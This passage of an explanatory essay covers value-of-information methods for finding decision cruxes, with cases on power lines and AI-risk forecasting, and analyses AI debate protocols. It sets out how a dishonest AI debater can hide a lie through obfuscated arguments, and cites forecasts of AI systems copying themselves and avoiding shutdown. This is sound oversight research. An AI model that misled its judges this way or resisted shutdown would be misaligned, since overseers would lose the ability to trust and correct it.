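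The third result limits only average spending. Contradictory verdicts can return the city to its original estimate, and because money already spent shouldn't affect the next choice, the city then has the same reason to continue as before. A sensible plan can therefore occasionally spend more than the decision was worth.

Hay and colleagues also showed that no method of scoring each question in isolation can always rank the questions correctly. In their example, a risky option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a safer one is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. If the known value is 0, investigating the risky option is worth 0.25 and investigating the safer one is worth nothing. If the known value is 1, investigating the risky option is still worth 0.25 but investigating the safer one is worth 0.375, so the order reverses even though neither uncertain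 option has changed.

### Weak evidence that adds up

The one-step rule also fails when one piece of evidence is too weak to change the choice but several together could. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) give the example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be reliable enough to show that a city is safe, but two or more together could be.

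Debates can work the same way. A single debate on admissions that is right 59% of the time is just below the break-even accuracy, so it is worth nothing to the city. But if two such debates both ruled for 20 admissions, the probability of 100 admissions would fall to 0.244 and the city would drop the zone. The two debates together are worth 0.15 and cost 0.1. This holds only if the debates' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when the judges are copies of one AI model.

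Callaway and colleagues estimated the value of a computation from two quantities that are easier to calculate. The value of one step is usually too low, and the value of perfect information is too high. Their program learned how to weight the two from many simulated decisions. They tested it on a yes-or-no prediction for which it could buy up to 29 pieces of evidence. Its results were at most about 5% below the best possible and on average 20% better than the one-step rule's.

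The value of perfect information deserved more weight when evidence was very cheap, and the value of one step was sufficient when evidence was expensive. It seems reasonable for a judge with cheap AI debates to consider joint values, and for a city hiring expert witnesses to rely more on the single list.

Even a crude method can be better than none. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that choosing computations at random takes the least computing but performs the worst, and that one-step methods have outperformed programs that did no metareasoning.

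### When a greedy choice is nearly best

A greedy method picks whichever item adds the most value at each step. Value is submodular, or has diminishing returns, when an item adds no more to a collection than it would have added to part of that collection. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives the example of sensors, where a new reading helps more when there are only a few others. If value is submodular, all items require the same resources and adding one never does harm, the greedy set is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best set of the same size.

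*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) extends the greedy set's guarantees to greedy conditional plans, provided the expected gain from an item never rises as more answers come in. Under that condition, a planner facing unequal costs should choose the item with the highest ratio of gain to cost.

The zone violates this condition. The value of learning about visitors rises from 0 to 0.2 if the health effect proves small, and the value of learning about lost trade then rises from 0 to 0.25 if visitors are coming. Any choice from a short list of options can behave like this, because an answer has no value until it moves the decision-maker past a switchover point, which may take several answers. Krause and Guestrin therefore say the greedy method has no performance guarantee in general.

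*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) offers weaker guarantees for problems that only partly meet the condition. These guarantees are based on a ratio that compares the gains from single items with the gain from a whole plan. At a weight of 0.3, the single gains are zero and the whole plan gains 0.27, so the ratio is zero and there is no guarantee. At the original weight, the greedy method happens to find the best plan for the zone.

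The city could get the guarantee back by aiming only to reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy. Returns would then never increase, because each independent fact contributes the same amount whichever others the city has debated. But the city would debate the running cost first, because its even odds make it the most uncertain of the four facts, even though it is the only one the city never debates under the best plan.

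## Cases in which analysts worked out which disputes mattered

The low-emission zone example has four disputed facts and a formula that nobody contests. A real controversy may have dozens of disputes, no agreed formula, and people who suspect the analyst of working for the other side. A few analysts have still worked out which disputes could change the decision, including a team that did so for California's power lines.

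### Power lines in California

Power lines produce weak electric and magnetic fields. Over two decades, several studies found a statistical link between exposure to these fields and cancer, but experts disagreed strongly about whether the fields cause it. Tardivat (1997), in *A decision analysis on powerline siting for a utility company*, counted 22 studies of people in their homes. Eight of the fourteen on childhood cancer found some association, but only two of the eight on adults did. In 2002 the International Agency for Research on Cancer rated the fields a possible cause of one cancer, childhood leukemia. California's health department reviewed the same human evidence that year but named three, according to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely and can lead to health-protective actions*.

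*Managing Potential Health Risks from Electric Powerlines* (von Winterfeldt, Eppel and colleagues, 2004) compared leaving power lines alone, burying them, and making cheaper changes such as rephasing, which rearranges the wires so that their magnetic fields partly cancel. The team scored the options on health, cost, reliability of supply, property values and many other effects.

The team could not settle whether the fields from power lines cause cancer. It mostly studied how the best option depended on the probability and seriousness of the hazard. It also built simple computer models in which stakeholders could enter their own assumptions and see what they implied for the decision. An opponent of the lines could check whether their own numbers supported burying them.

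Stakeholders in such a dispute raise many concerns. In Tardivat's thesis, a simplified case about a rural line for which von Winterfeldt was an advisor, the utility company named fourteen objectives and residents named eleven, from cancer to radio interference. In the California study, von Winterfeldt and colleagues found that only health risks, costs, service reliability and property values could affect the decision. The best option depended on how likely the fields were to be harmful, how serious that harm would be, who would pay for reducing the fields, and how property values would change.

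A simplified formula, not taken from the study, helps explain why these factors belong together. Let p be the probability that the fields are harmful, S the value of the harm that burying a line would prevent if they are, V the resulting rise in the value of nearby homes, and C the extra cost. Burying the line has a net benefit of pS + V − C, so the switchover point is p = (C − V)/S. If V is larger than C, burying the line is worthwhile even if the fields are harmless, so the dispute about cancer doesn't affect the decision. The dispute is also irrelevant if C is larger than S + V, because burying the line is then a mistake even if the fields are harmful.

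Who pays determines whose costs count. Homeowners along the route who pay only a small part of the bill may reasonably want the line buried at a probability too low to persuade customers elsewhere in the state.

The study did not resolve the scientific dispute, and von Winterfeldt and colleagues did not claim that it had. *Lessons and Perspectives from a 25-Year Bioelectromagnetics Research Program* reports that researchers had still not settled the question after 25 years of work.

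The study did not settle the policy either. Microwave News' *EMF Decision Time in California* (2004) reported that the state health department's program on the fields had taken eight years and cost more than $7 million. That August the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's power companies, began reviewing rules it had first adopted in 1993. At the same meeting, the commission ordered a utility to bury a new line eleven feet deep near homes and schools, according to Microwave News' *California PUC Review EMF Policies*.

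The California Public Utilities Commission's *Opinion on Commission Policies Addressing Electromagnetic Fields Emanating from Regulated Utility Facilities* (2006) then kept the existing policy, under which utilities take only free or cheap measures on new projects. The benchmark for "cheap" stayed at 4% of a project's cost, so the dollar amount rises with that cost, whereas the switchover point depends on the probability and severity of the harm.

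*Health-Economics Analyses Applied to ELF Electric and Magnetic Fields* (2016) compared analyses from California, the Netherlands, Britain and Israel. Under their assumptions, cheap measures such as rephasing could be justified in some circumstances, but burying lines could not. The British and Israeli analyses influenced national policy. The Californian analysis may have informed the debate, but the policy did not follow directly from it.

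The analysts worked under scrutiny from interested parties throughout, and in *Structuring decision problems*, von Winterfeldt and Fasolo (2009) acknowledge "some successes and some missteps" in how they set up the problem. A disagreement about fairness would have been hard for any such model to capture. According to *Policy Implications*, Raymond Neutra, one of the study's authors, observed that people who weigh costs against benefits are very uncomfortable with questions of fairness, and that advocates of environmental justice are just as uncomfortable with costs and benefits. A switchover point will not persuade somebody who thinks it wrong to expose a poor neighborhood to a risk, whatever it would cost to avoid.

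### Decisions that did not need agreement on the facts

Three cases from Phillips's consulting career ended in a clear decision even though the people involved still disagreed about the inputs. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes one in which a British manufacturer's best-selling product had nearly killed a user. The managing director wanted a safer design, but the board had rejected the idea for eleven months. Phillips helped build a decision tree with 50 paths, which gave the new design an expected value of £81.6 million and the old one £77.2 million.

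Three board members disputed some of the figures, so Phillips entered their changes during the meeting. The old product came out ahead only when all three sets of changes were made together. No member believed all three, so the board approved the new design.

The board's reasoning was a little too quick, because all three objections could be right even if nobody in the room believed all three. If each had an even chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three were. Whether that possibility was worth investigating depended on how much the company would lose if it were true, which can't be determined by counting who believes what.

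The managing director also noticed that the new design was worth £88.8 million if its launch went smoothly, £11.6 million more than the old product. He asked whether it would be justified to spend up to £11.6 million to ensure a smooth launch, and Phillips agreed. The limit should have been £7.2 million, because the company was going to launch the new design anyway and already expected £81.6 million from it. The mistake did no harm, since the managing director expected to get close to a smooth launch for less than £5.8 million.

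In another case, a British government committee compared options for storing nuclear waste with options for burying it deep underground, using 26 criteria. Outside experts scored the options, and groups including local governments, environmental organizations and members of the public weighted the criteria. Deep burial ranked above storage under every group's weights. Using scores chosen to count against it reduced its lead only modestly.

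One committee member, a former chair of Greenpeace in Britain, had said he would never allow deep disposal because all rock is cracked and radiation would eventually escape. When Phillips later asked why he had changed his mind, he replied, "Because all the other options are ..." He apparently changed his choice without changing his belief about the rock. The government accepted deep disposal in 2006 but had still not chosen a site nineteen years later.

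In the third case, the European Medicines Agency had to decide during the 2009 flu pandemic whether to approve vaccines at the end of September or wait a month for fuller trial data. Its staff estimated that early approval would prevent about 75,000 deaths and serious illnesses. Doubts about the vaccines' safety and effectiveness could reverse the choice only at extreme probabilities that nobody believed. The remaining dispute was over how severe the pandemic would be. Waiting would be justified if the probability of a moderate pandemic was above 0.84, and nobody at the first meeting thought it was that high.

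The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic turned out milder than the one in 1918. One mild pandemic doesn't show that the experts' probabilities were wrong, but the reassurance a switchover point gives depends on how well people judge the chance that the true value lies beyond it.

### Measuring how far a fact would move a belief

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the cruxes in a dispute with no agreed decision model. They brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Half were specialists worried about AI, and half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters, meaning generalists with an excellent record in forecasting. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse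 lasting at least a million years.

The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. Participants then gave quick forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four.

For each possible crux, a participant estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers used these answers to calculate what they call the question's value of information (VOI), which is how far the answer is expected to move a person's belief. This differs from EVPPI, which measures how much the answer is expected to improve a choice.

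Let p be someone's current probability of catastrophe and q their probability after learning the answer. The distance between the two beliefs is

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The VOI is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If they do, her risk estimate rises to 28%, and if they don't, it falls to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the distances between her original and revised estimates are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

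That number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by the VOI of a perfect question, one whose answer would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Alice's question has about 2% of that maximum VOI, which was typical of the questions that ranked highest for the worried group.

The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to a pair of people. It measures how much learning the answer to a question would reduce their disagreement, on average, and is negative if they would disagree more. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only because Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. Learning whether the growth happens would remove almost all of their disagreement, so this question has 99.3% of the maximum VOD.

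### The best crux closed a twentieth of the gap

Nothing the participants found came close to that. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether an evaluation group would conclude by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one skeptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%.

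Eight weeks of argument did little better at changing forecasts. The median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the policy response to AI, not because of anything the skeptics said. Each side could summarize the other's best arguments well, so the participants had apparently understood each other.

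A low forecast limits how much a forecaster can expect to learn. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving above 1%, because the average of a person's possible future beliefs has to equal their current one. The median skeptic would have moved to 1% if the evaluators had found certain dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to close much of the gap, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This argument holds when people expect similar events in the near future but differ about what those events would mean. It doesn't always hold, as Alice and Bob's disagreement about growth shows. The researchers also didn't ask how participants would react to several surprises at once,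 so they could not detect questions that matter only in combination.

Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year or more until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, both common topics in arguments about AI risk. Some of the six may have scored zero because of their wording, since participants spent at most ten minutes on each.

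The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates by 2030, and for worried participants, it was whether certain alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would halve theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because trusted peers changing their minds would signal important new evidence. Such questions make sense for forecasting, but two debaters can't do much with them because they would need the evidence itself.

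### Belief can move without changing the choice

A fact can have a large VOI without being a crux in the sense used for the zone. Suppose the city's ultimate question is whether the zone will leave it worse off than no zone would, and the probability that it will is about 0.55. The table shows how each answer would change that probability and what share of the maximum VOI each fact would provide.

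| Disputed fact | Probability that the zone loses money | Share of maximum VOI | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | 0 if 100 avoided, 0.91 if 20 | 74% | 1.5 |
| Visitors | 0.075 if they come, 0.60 if not | 8% | 0 |
| Lost trade | 0.57 if lost, 0.54 if not | 0.05% | 0.575 |
| Running cost | 0.555 if high, 0.54 if low | 0.02% | 0.15 |

Learning that visitors will come would cut the probability of a loss from 0.55 to 0.075 but would not change the city's choice. Learning the running cost, which is a crux, would hardly change that probability. By VOI, whether visitors will come is about 500 times as informative as the running cost.

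Like the measures Felli and Hazen criticized, VOI leaves out the size of a gain or loss. Losing the shops' trade seldom turns a profitable zone into a losing one, but it makes every loss 4 larger and every gain 4 smaller. A different ultimate question would change the ranking, but it would still be a ranking of beliefs.

The same gap appears in the dispute over AI. One skeptic in the study said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do 100,000 times as much harm as the rule, the rule is worth adopting at any risk above 0.01%, so the median skeptic at 0.12% and the median worried participant at 20% should both support it. If a catastrophe would do only 1,000 times as much harm, the switchover point is 1%, which lies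 between their estimates, so their disagreement affects whether to adopt the rule.

Rosenberg and colleagues were studying why people disagree, and VOI is a reasonable measure for that purpose. It is also useful when nobody yet knows which decisions the answer will inform. Someone choosing between particular policies should calculate the expected gain instead.

### Better questions from interviews

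Asking experts for cruxes seems to produce better questions than looking at what people already discuss. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. They promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

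The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters judged each one in about a minute. The researchers used these judgments, along with those of colleagues standing in for the specialists, to choose a smaller set. The same eight superforecasters then spent about twenty minutes on each question in that set. For comparison, they also rated the AI questions with the most users on two public forecasting sites.

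Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions settled between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response, provided 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

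The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. People on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular ones for what they would reveal about extinction. The eight raters had helped pick the interview questions, which gave those questions an advantage. With so few raters, one person's strong reaction could dominate an average, and every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it.

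The first round of selection was also unreliable. The researchers included a question drawn at random from those that had scored badly, about AI systems making purchases on their own, and the specialists later ranked it second among the questions for 2030. Quick judgments about which disputes matter can evidently miss good ones.

The method also took a lot of work, with more than twenty interviews and 75 questions to write. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work. This much work would be easier to justify for a major public decision than for a city's traffic scheme.

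### Which disputes go to trial

American civil courts have a rule for dropping disputes that cannot affect the result. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge decides a case without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law favors the side asking for judgment. In *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), the Supreme Court explained that a fact is material if it might affect the outcome under the governing law. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could decide it in favor of the side opposing the request.

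A material fact resembles a factual crux in decision analysis, with the law in place of the stated value weights. A genuine dispute resembles one in which an estimate could plausibly be on the other side of its switchover point.

The rule also avoids the mistake of testing disputes only one at a time. The judge considers all of the opposing side's disputed facts together, because the judge must accept that side's evidence and draw all reasonable inferences in its favor. Suppose the city that values an avoided admission at 0.3, and so has no single crux, asks for judgment in favor of the zone. If the judge assumes 20 avoided admissions, the high running cost, lost trade and no visitors, the zone scores 6 − 5 − 4 = −3, and the case goes to trial.

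The drawback of this caution is that the rule ignores probabilities, apart from the test of what a reasonable jury could find. An unlikely but credible combination of facts will send a case to trial even if the trial costs more than the expected benefit of getting the answer right.

### Wanting facts that cannot matter

Without such a rule, people often seek information that could not change their choice. In 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron, Jane Beattie and John Hershey reported experiments on imaginary medical tests. In one problem, a patient has an 80% chance of having one disease and otherwise has one of two others. Each disease has its own treatment. A scan is always positive for the second disease and always negative for the third, but for the first it is equally likely to be positive or negative.

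Many participants wanted the scan, although it cannot change the treatment. The probability that a patient has the first disease and tests positive is 0.4, compared with at most 0.2 for the second disease, so the first is still at least twice as likely after a positive result. The same reasoning applies to the third disease after a negative result, so the doctor should treat the first disease either way.

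People will also pay for information that is unlikely to change their decision. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. When told to imagine that they had passed, 54% said they would buy it, and when told to imagine that they had failed, 57% did. When the result was still unknown, only 32% would buy at once, and 61% preferred to pay a nonrefundable $5 to keep the offer open until they knew the result.

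For most of these students, the result would probably have made no difference. Different students answered each version, so some may have wanted the holiday only after one of the two results. Tversky and Shafir argued that students had a good reason to go in either case, as a celebration or as a consolation, but had no definite reason without the result. A judge may feel the same need to know before ruling, even when both answers support the same ruling. One remedy is to write down, before debating a fact, what the judge would choose after each answer.

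## How existing debate protocols choose the next subclaim

The designers of AI debate protocols also had to decide which disputes to pursue, but their goal was for a judge who reads very little to reject false claims. Their rules therefore send the debate wherever a falsehood is most likely to be exposed. The rules differ in who picks the subclaim and how much that debater has to know.

### The opponent attacks what looks false

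In the original form of recursive debate, Bob picks the subclaim he thinks is false, such as the half of the range with the wrong count in the prime-counting debate. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Bob needs because he can't know which half of the range has the wrong count unless he can count the primes himself.

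With limited computing power, Bob may know that a claim is false but be unable to find the error. The standard example is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the product is not prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find its factors, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the whole numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Only one of these claims is false. Bob can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but he would have to find the factor to know which claim is false. If he guesses, he has one chance in ten of being right, and Alice then splits the chosen range into ten again. This continues for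 about 308 rounds, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10^308.

This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument split into subclaims so that neither debater can find the faulty one, though both may know that one exists. Alice doesn't need to know where the factor is either.

Obfuscation also works outside number theory. Suppose both debaters know that the zone will not avoid 100 admissions, but Alice says it will. She picks a statement that neither of them can settle, such as "the city's air monitors read too low last winter", and offers two subclaims:

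- The monitors read too low.
- If the monitors read too low, the zone will avoid 100 admissions.

Under the usual logical reading of "if", exactly one of these subclaims is false. If the monitors did read too low, the second is false, and otherwise the first is. Bob can't tell which, and Alice can split each subclaim again in the same way. He can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about a long, sound argument.

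*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) reports that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments. Nobody knows how common they would be in practice. Beth Barnes, who described the problem in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that her recipe for obfuscating any claim may fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know.

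One remedy is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) presents protocols in which an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. But Alice must write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could check. For a city's decision, she would have to write out the case for every study, survey and bill behind every estimate.

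### The prover disputes a probability

Prover-estimator debate keeps recursion but no longer asks Bob to find the false subclaim. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each subclaim is. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His probability for one may depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
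4. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. That subclaim becomes the current claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach a claim that the judge can assess directly.

Alice scores points in each round if Bob contradicts himself in the direction she named. For example, Bob might give a claim a probability of 0.3 while his probabilities for its subclaims together imply 0.8. Alice then gains points in proportion to the 0.5 gap if she said 0.3 was too low, and loses the same number if she said it was too high. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's probabilities for the subclaims. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

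Under this scoring, Alice gains nothing on average from the factoring trick. Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and gives each of Alice's ten claims a probability of 0.9. Alice picks a range and says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high. If she says "too low", she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1, the amount by which Bob's estimate is off. The tenth time, she is wrong and loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and it is also 0 if she says "too high". If she splits the chosen range again, Bob gives each new claim 0.99. He never finds the factor, but Alice can't find it either, so she can't show that his probabilities are wrong.

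Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum average score in this game, whatever Bob does, if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable (a condition explained below). They also proved that if Alice often lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average score below that minimum and takes not much more computing than her own. His strategy works even if her argument is unstable. Training that rewards both debaters by their scores should therefore lead Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly.

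The guarantee has limits that matter for a single decision like the city's:

- It holds on average over many questions. A particular lie can still pay off.
- Bob's strategy is a response to Alice's, so he has to adapt to her before the guarantee applies.
- In the proof, the limit on Bob's computing grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim in a step. That is affordable for four facts about a zone, but not for 99 research papers.
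- The two debaters must have similar abilities. Irving wrote in reply to a reader that a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Stability and the 2026 correction

An argument is stable if its conclusion is unlikely to flip when each subclaim has only a small chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this precisely with a number, ρ (rho), where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

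An honest Alice needs her argument to be stable. Otherwise, Bob could tell a big lie about the main claim and support it with probabilities that are only slightly off for each of many subclaims, leaving Alice no large error to point to. In a stable argument, errors that small can't add up to a big lie about the main claim.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and in fact all of them do. Bob gives each paper a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that 50 or more papers are wrong is practically zero. But Bob can instead claim a 19.8% chance that some 50 of the papers are wrong together, without saying which 50. Each paper still has only a 10% chance of being wrong (0.198 × 50/99), but the conclusion is now 19.8 percentage points less likely. No other arrangement of 10% doubts lowers its probability more, so ρ is 1.98.

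The first version of the paper, from June 2025, did not cover this kind of lie. It tested an argument only against errors that stay small whatever the other answers turn out to be. Bob's error does not stay small, because learning that one paper is wrong raises the chance that the next one is wrong from 10% to 50%. The proofs in that version also required errors to shrink by at least half between the subclaims and the conclusion. No argument can guarantee this when errors occur together. If reversing some set of answers would flip the conclusion, Bob can claim a 10% chance that they are all wrong at once, which also puts the conclusion off by 10 percentage points.

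The corrected version, from July 2026, closes the gap by using the overall probability of each subclaim. It allows an error to be up to ρ times smaller on the subclaims than on the claim above them, and gives each round ρ times the weight of the one before. If Bob hides a lie by spreading it over the subclaims, Alice can only point to a smaller error, but the next round's greater weight makes up for the difference.

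The 2025 version stabilized arguments in which every step must hold by backing each step with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. By the corrected measure, this doesn't help. An argument with three necessary steps has a ρ of 3. If 99 papers back each step, ρ rises to 3 × 1.98 = 5.94, because Bob can now cast doubt on half the papers behind any one step.

A high ρ no longer disqualifies an argument, but it makes training slow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the debaters need on the order of ρ^d debates, where d is the number of levels, before the scores provide a useful training signal. With three levels, that is about 8 debates for a claim decided by the majority of 99 papers and about 1,000 for an argument with ten necessary steps at each level.

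Barnes's main objection, made to the 2025 version, is that the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first led her to describe the problem. A judge could avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same, which are often long chains in which every step matters. Her objection still seems right after the correction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that a prover may know the right answer but have only an unstable argument for it. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence, which include most of the disputes about the zone.

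Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models this way. The prover and the estimator were copies of one small model, with 1 billion parameters in the main runs and up to 8 billion in others, and they argued about multiple-choice questions on long passages. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. Training hardly changed the prover. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the question and the estimator kept giving probabilities close to 50%.

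Guan and Hou attribute these failures to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and not just to scale. Their experiment can't really separate these two explanations, because the debates were shallow, the largest model took four days to train for 120 steps, and none of the tests involved obfuscated arguments. If a prover can't yet break a question into relevant subclaims, its debates provide little evidence about whether the rule for choosing among them works.

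### The opponent samples at random

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 gives the choice back to Bob, who has to understand how the argument fits together but does not need to know which subclaim is false.

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one yes or no. If her answers don't imply her claim, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors in those answers. If the number is above a limit agreed in advance, Alice loses.
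3. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of levels, the judge rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if the ruling agrees with her answer.

The number in step 2 is the fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily errors in subclaims can flip a conclusion while each error stays hard to catch. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces its definition to work from 2013 and 2016 on how many parts of an input a program has to read.

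To calculate the fractional block sensitivity, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more. Every set of answers that would flip the conclusion if they were all reversed must have a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this requirement. Bob finds it by solving a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. He then picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight in the solution divided by the total.

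These odds work because, if Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would flip it. Her wrong answers are therefore one of the sets Bob considered, and their total weight is at least 1. If the total weight of all the subclaims is ρ, Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use ρ for both stability and fractional block sensitivity because the two numbers are the same. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated at the true answers, is at most ρ.

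Li and colleagues' main example is again a claim that is true if most papers on a subject support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly on her list. These make up at least a quarter of the list, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one when he draws from it at random, and the fractional block sensitivity is 4. The exact figures for 99 papers are slightly different.

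| Alice's argument about 99 papers | Wrong answers needed to flip it | Fractional block sensitivity | Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 | 66/17, about 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| All 99 support the claim, and all must | 1 | 99 | at least 1% |

In the second row, a single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so each needs a weight of 1. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure, but with a limit of 4, Alice loses as soon as he shows how sensitive her argument is. The third row is a logical AND, so the conclusion fails if any one part fails.

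Li and colleagues defend the limit by arguing that people should be suspicious of an argument that rests on fuzzy judgments and would collapse if one of them were wrong. That is reasonable advice for deciding whether to believe a research finding. It is harder to accept for a decision, since a city has to choose even when the evidence is nearly balanced, which is when learning a fact tends to be worth most.

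### How often a lie gets caught

Bob's chance of picking a wrong answer applies at every level, so a debate with d levels catches a false main claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If there are three levels and the limit ρ is 4, that probability is at least 1/64. The debaters can repeat the debate, and after 191 debates the chance of having caught the lie at least once is above 95%. That takes far fewer rulings than a judge would need to check the nearly one million endpoints in the tree of papers.

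If Alice is honest, her answers are correct, and her argument is under the limit, she wins every one of those debates, whatever Bob does. Honest play is therefore each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question separately. Prover-estimator debate offers a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average and requires Bob to adapt to Alice.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better under the same conditions. If every step of an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who asks the judge m questions can tell a true conclusion from a false one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d over someone who learns nothing, where d is the number of levels. To be right 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With three levels and a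 ρ of 4, that is 58 questions, while 191 are enough for the protocol.

However a checker with few questions spreads them over the endpoints, at least one set of answers that could flip the conclusion is rarely checked. The proof uses a false version of the argument whose errors are in that set. This works even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument from the start.

The result treats the judge as a black box: the checker can ask for rulings but can't examine how the judge reaches them. It also assumes every endpoint has a different question. Li and colleagues think a better protocol would have to relax the black-box assumption. They find it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgment like computer code, but leave open whether a milder relaxation would help.

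### The rules applied to the zone

The protocol of Li and colleagues requires an agreed formula that turns the answers to the subclaims into a conclusion. The city's decision model can serve as that formula, with the four disputed facts as subclaims and a tie counting as a decision against the zone. Across the sixteen combinations of answers, the model then reduces to the rule that the zone is better if it avoids 100 admissions, or if visitors come and the shops keep their trade.

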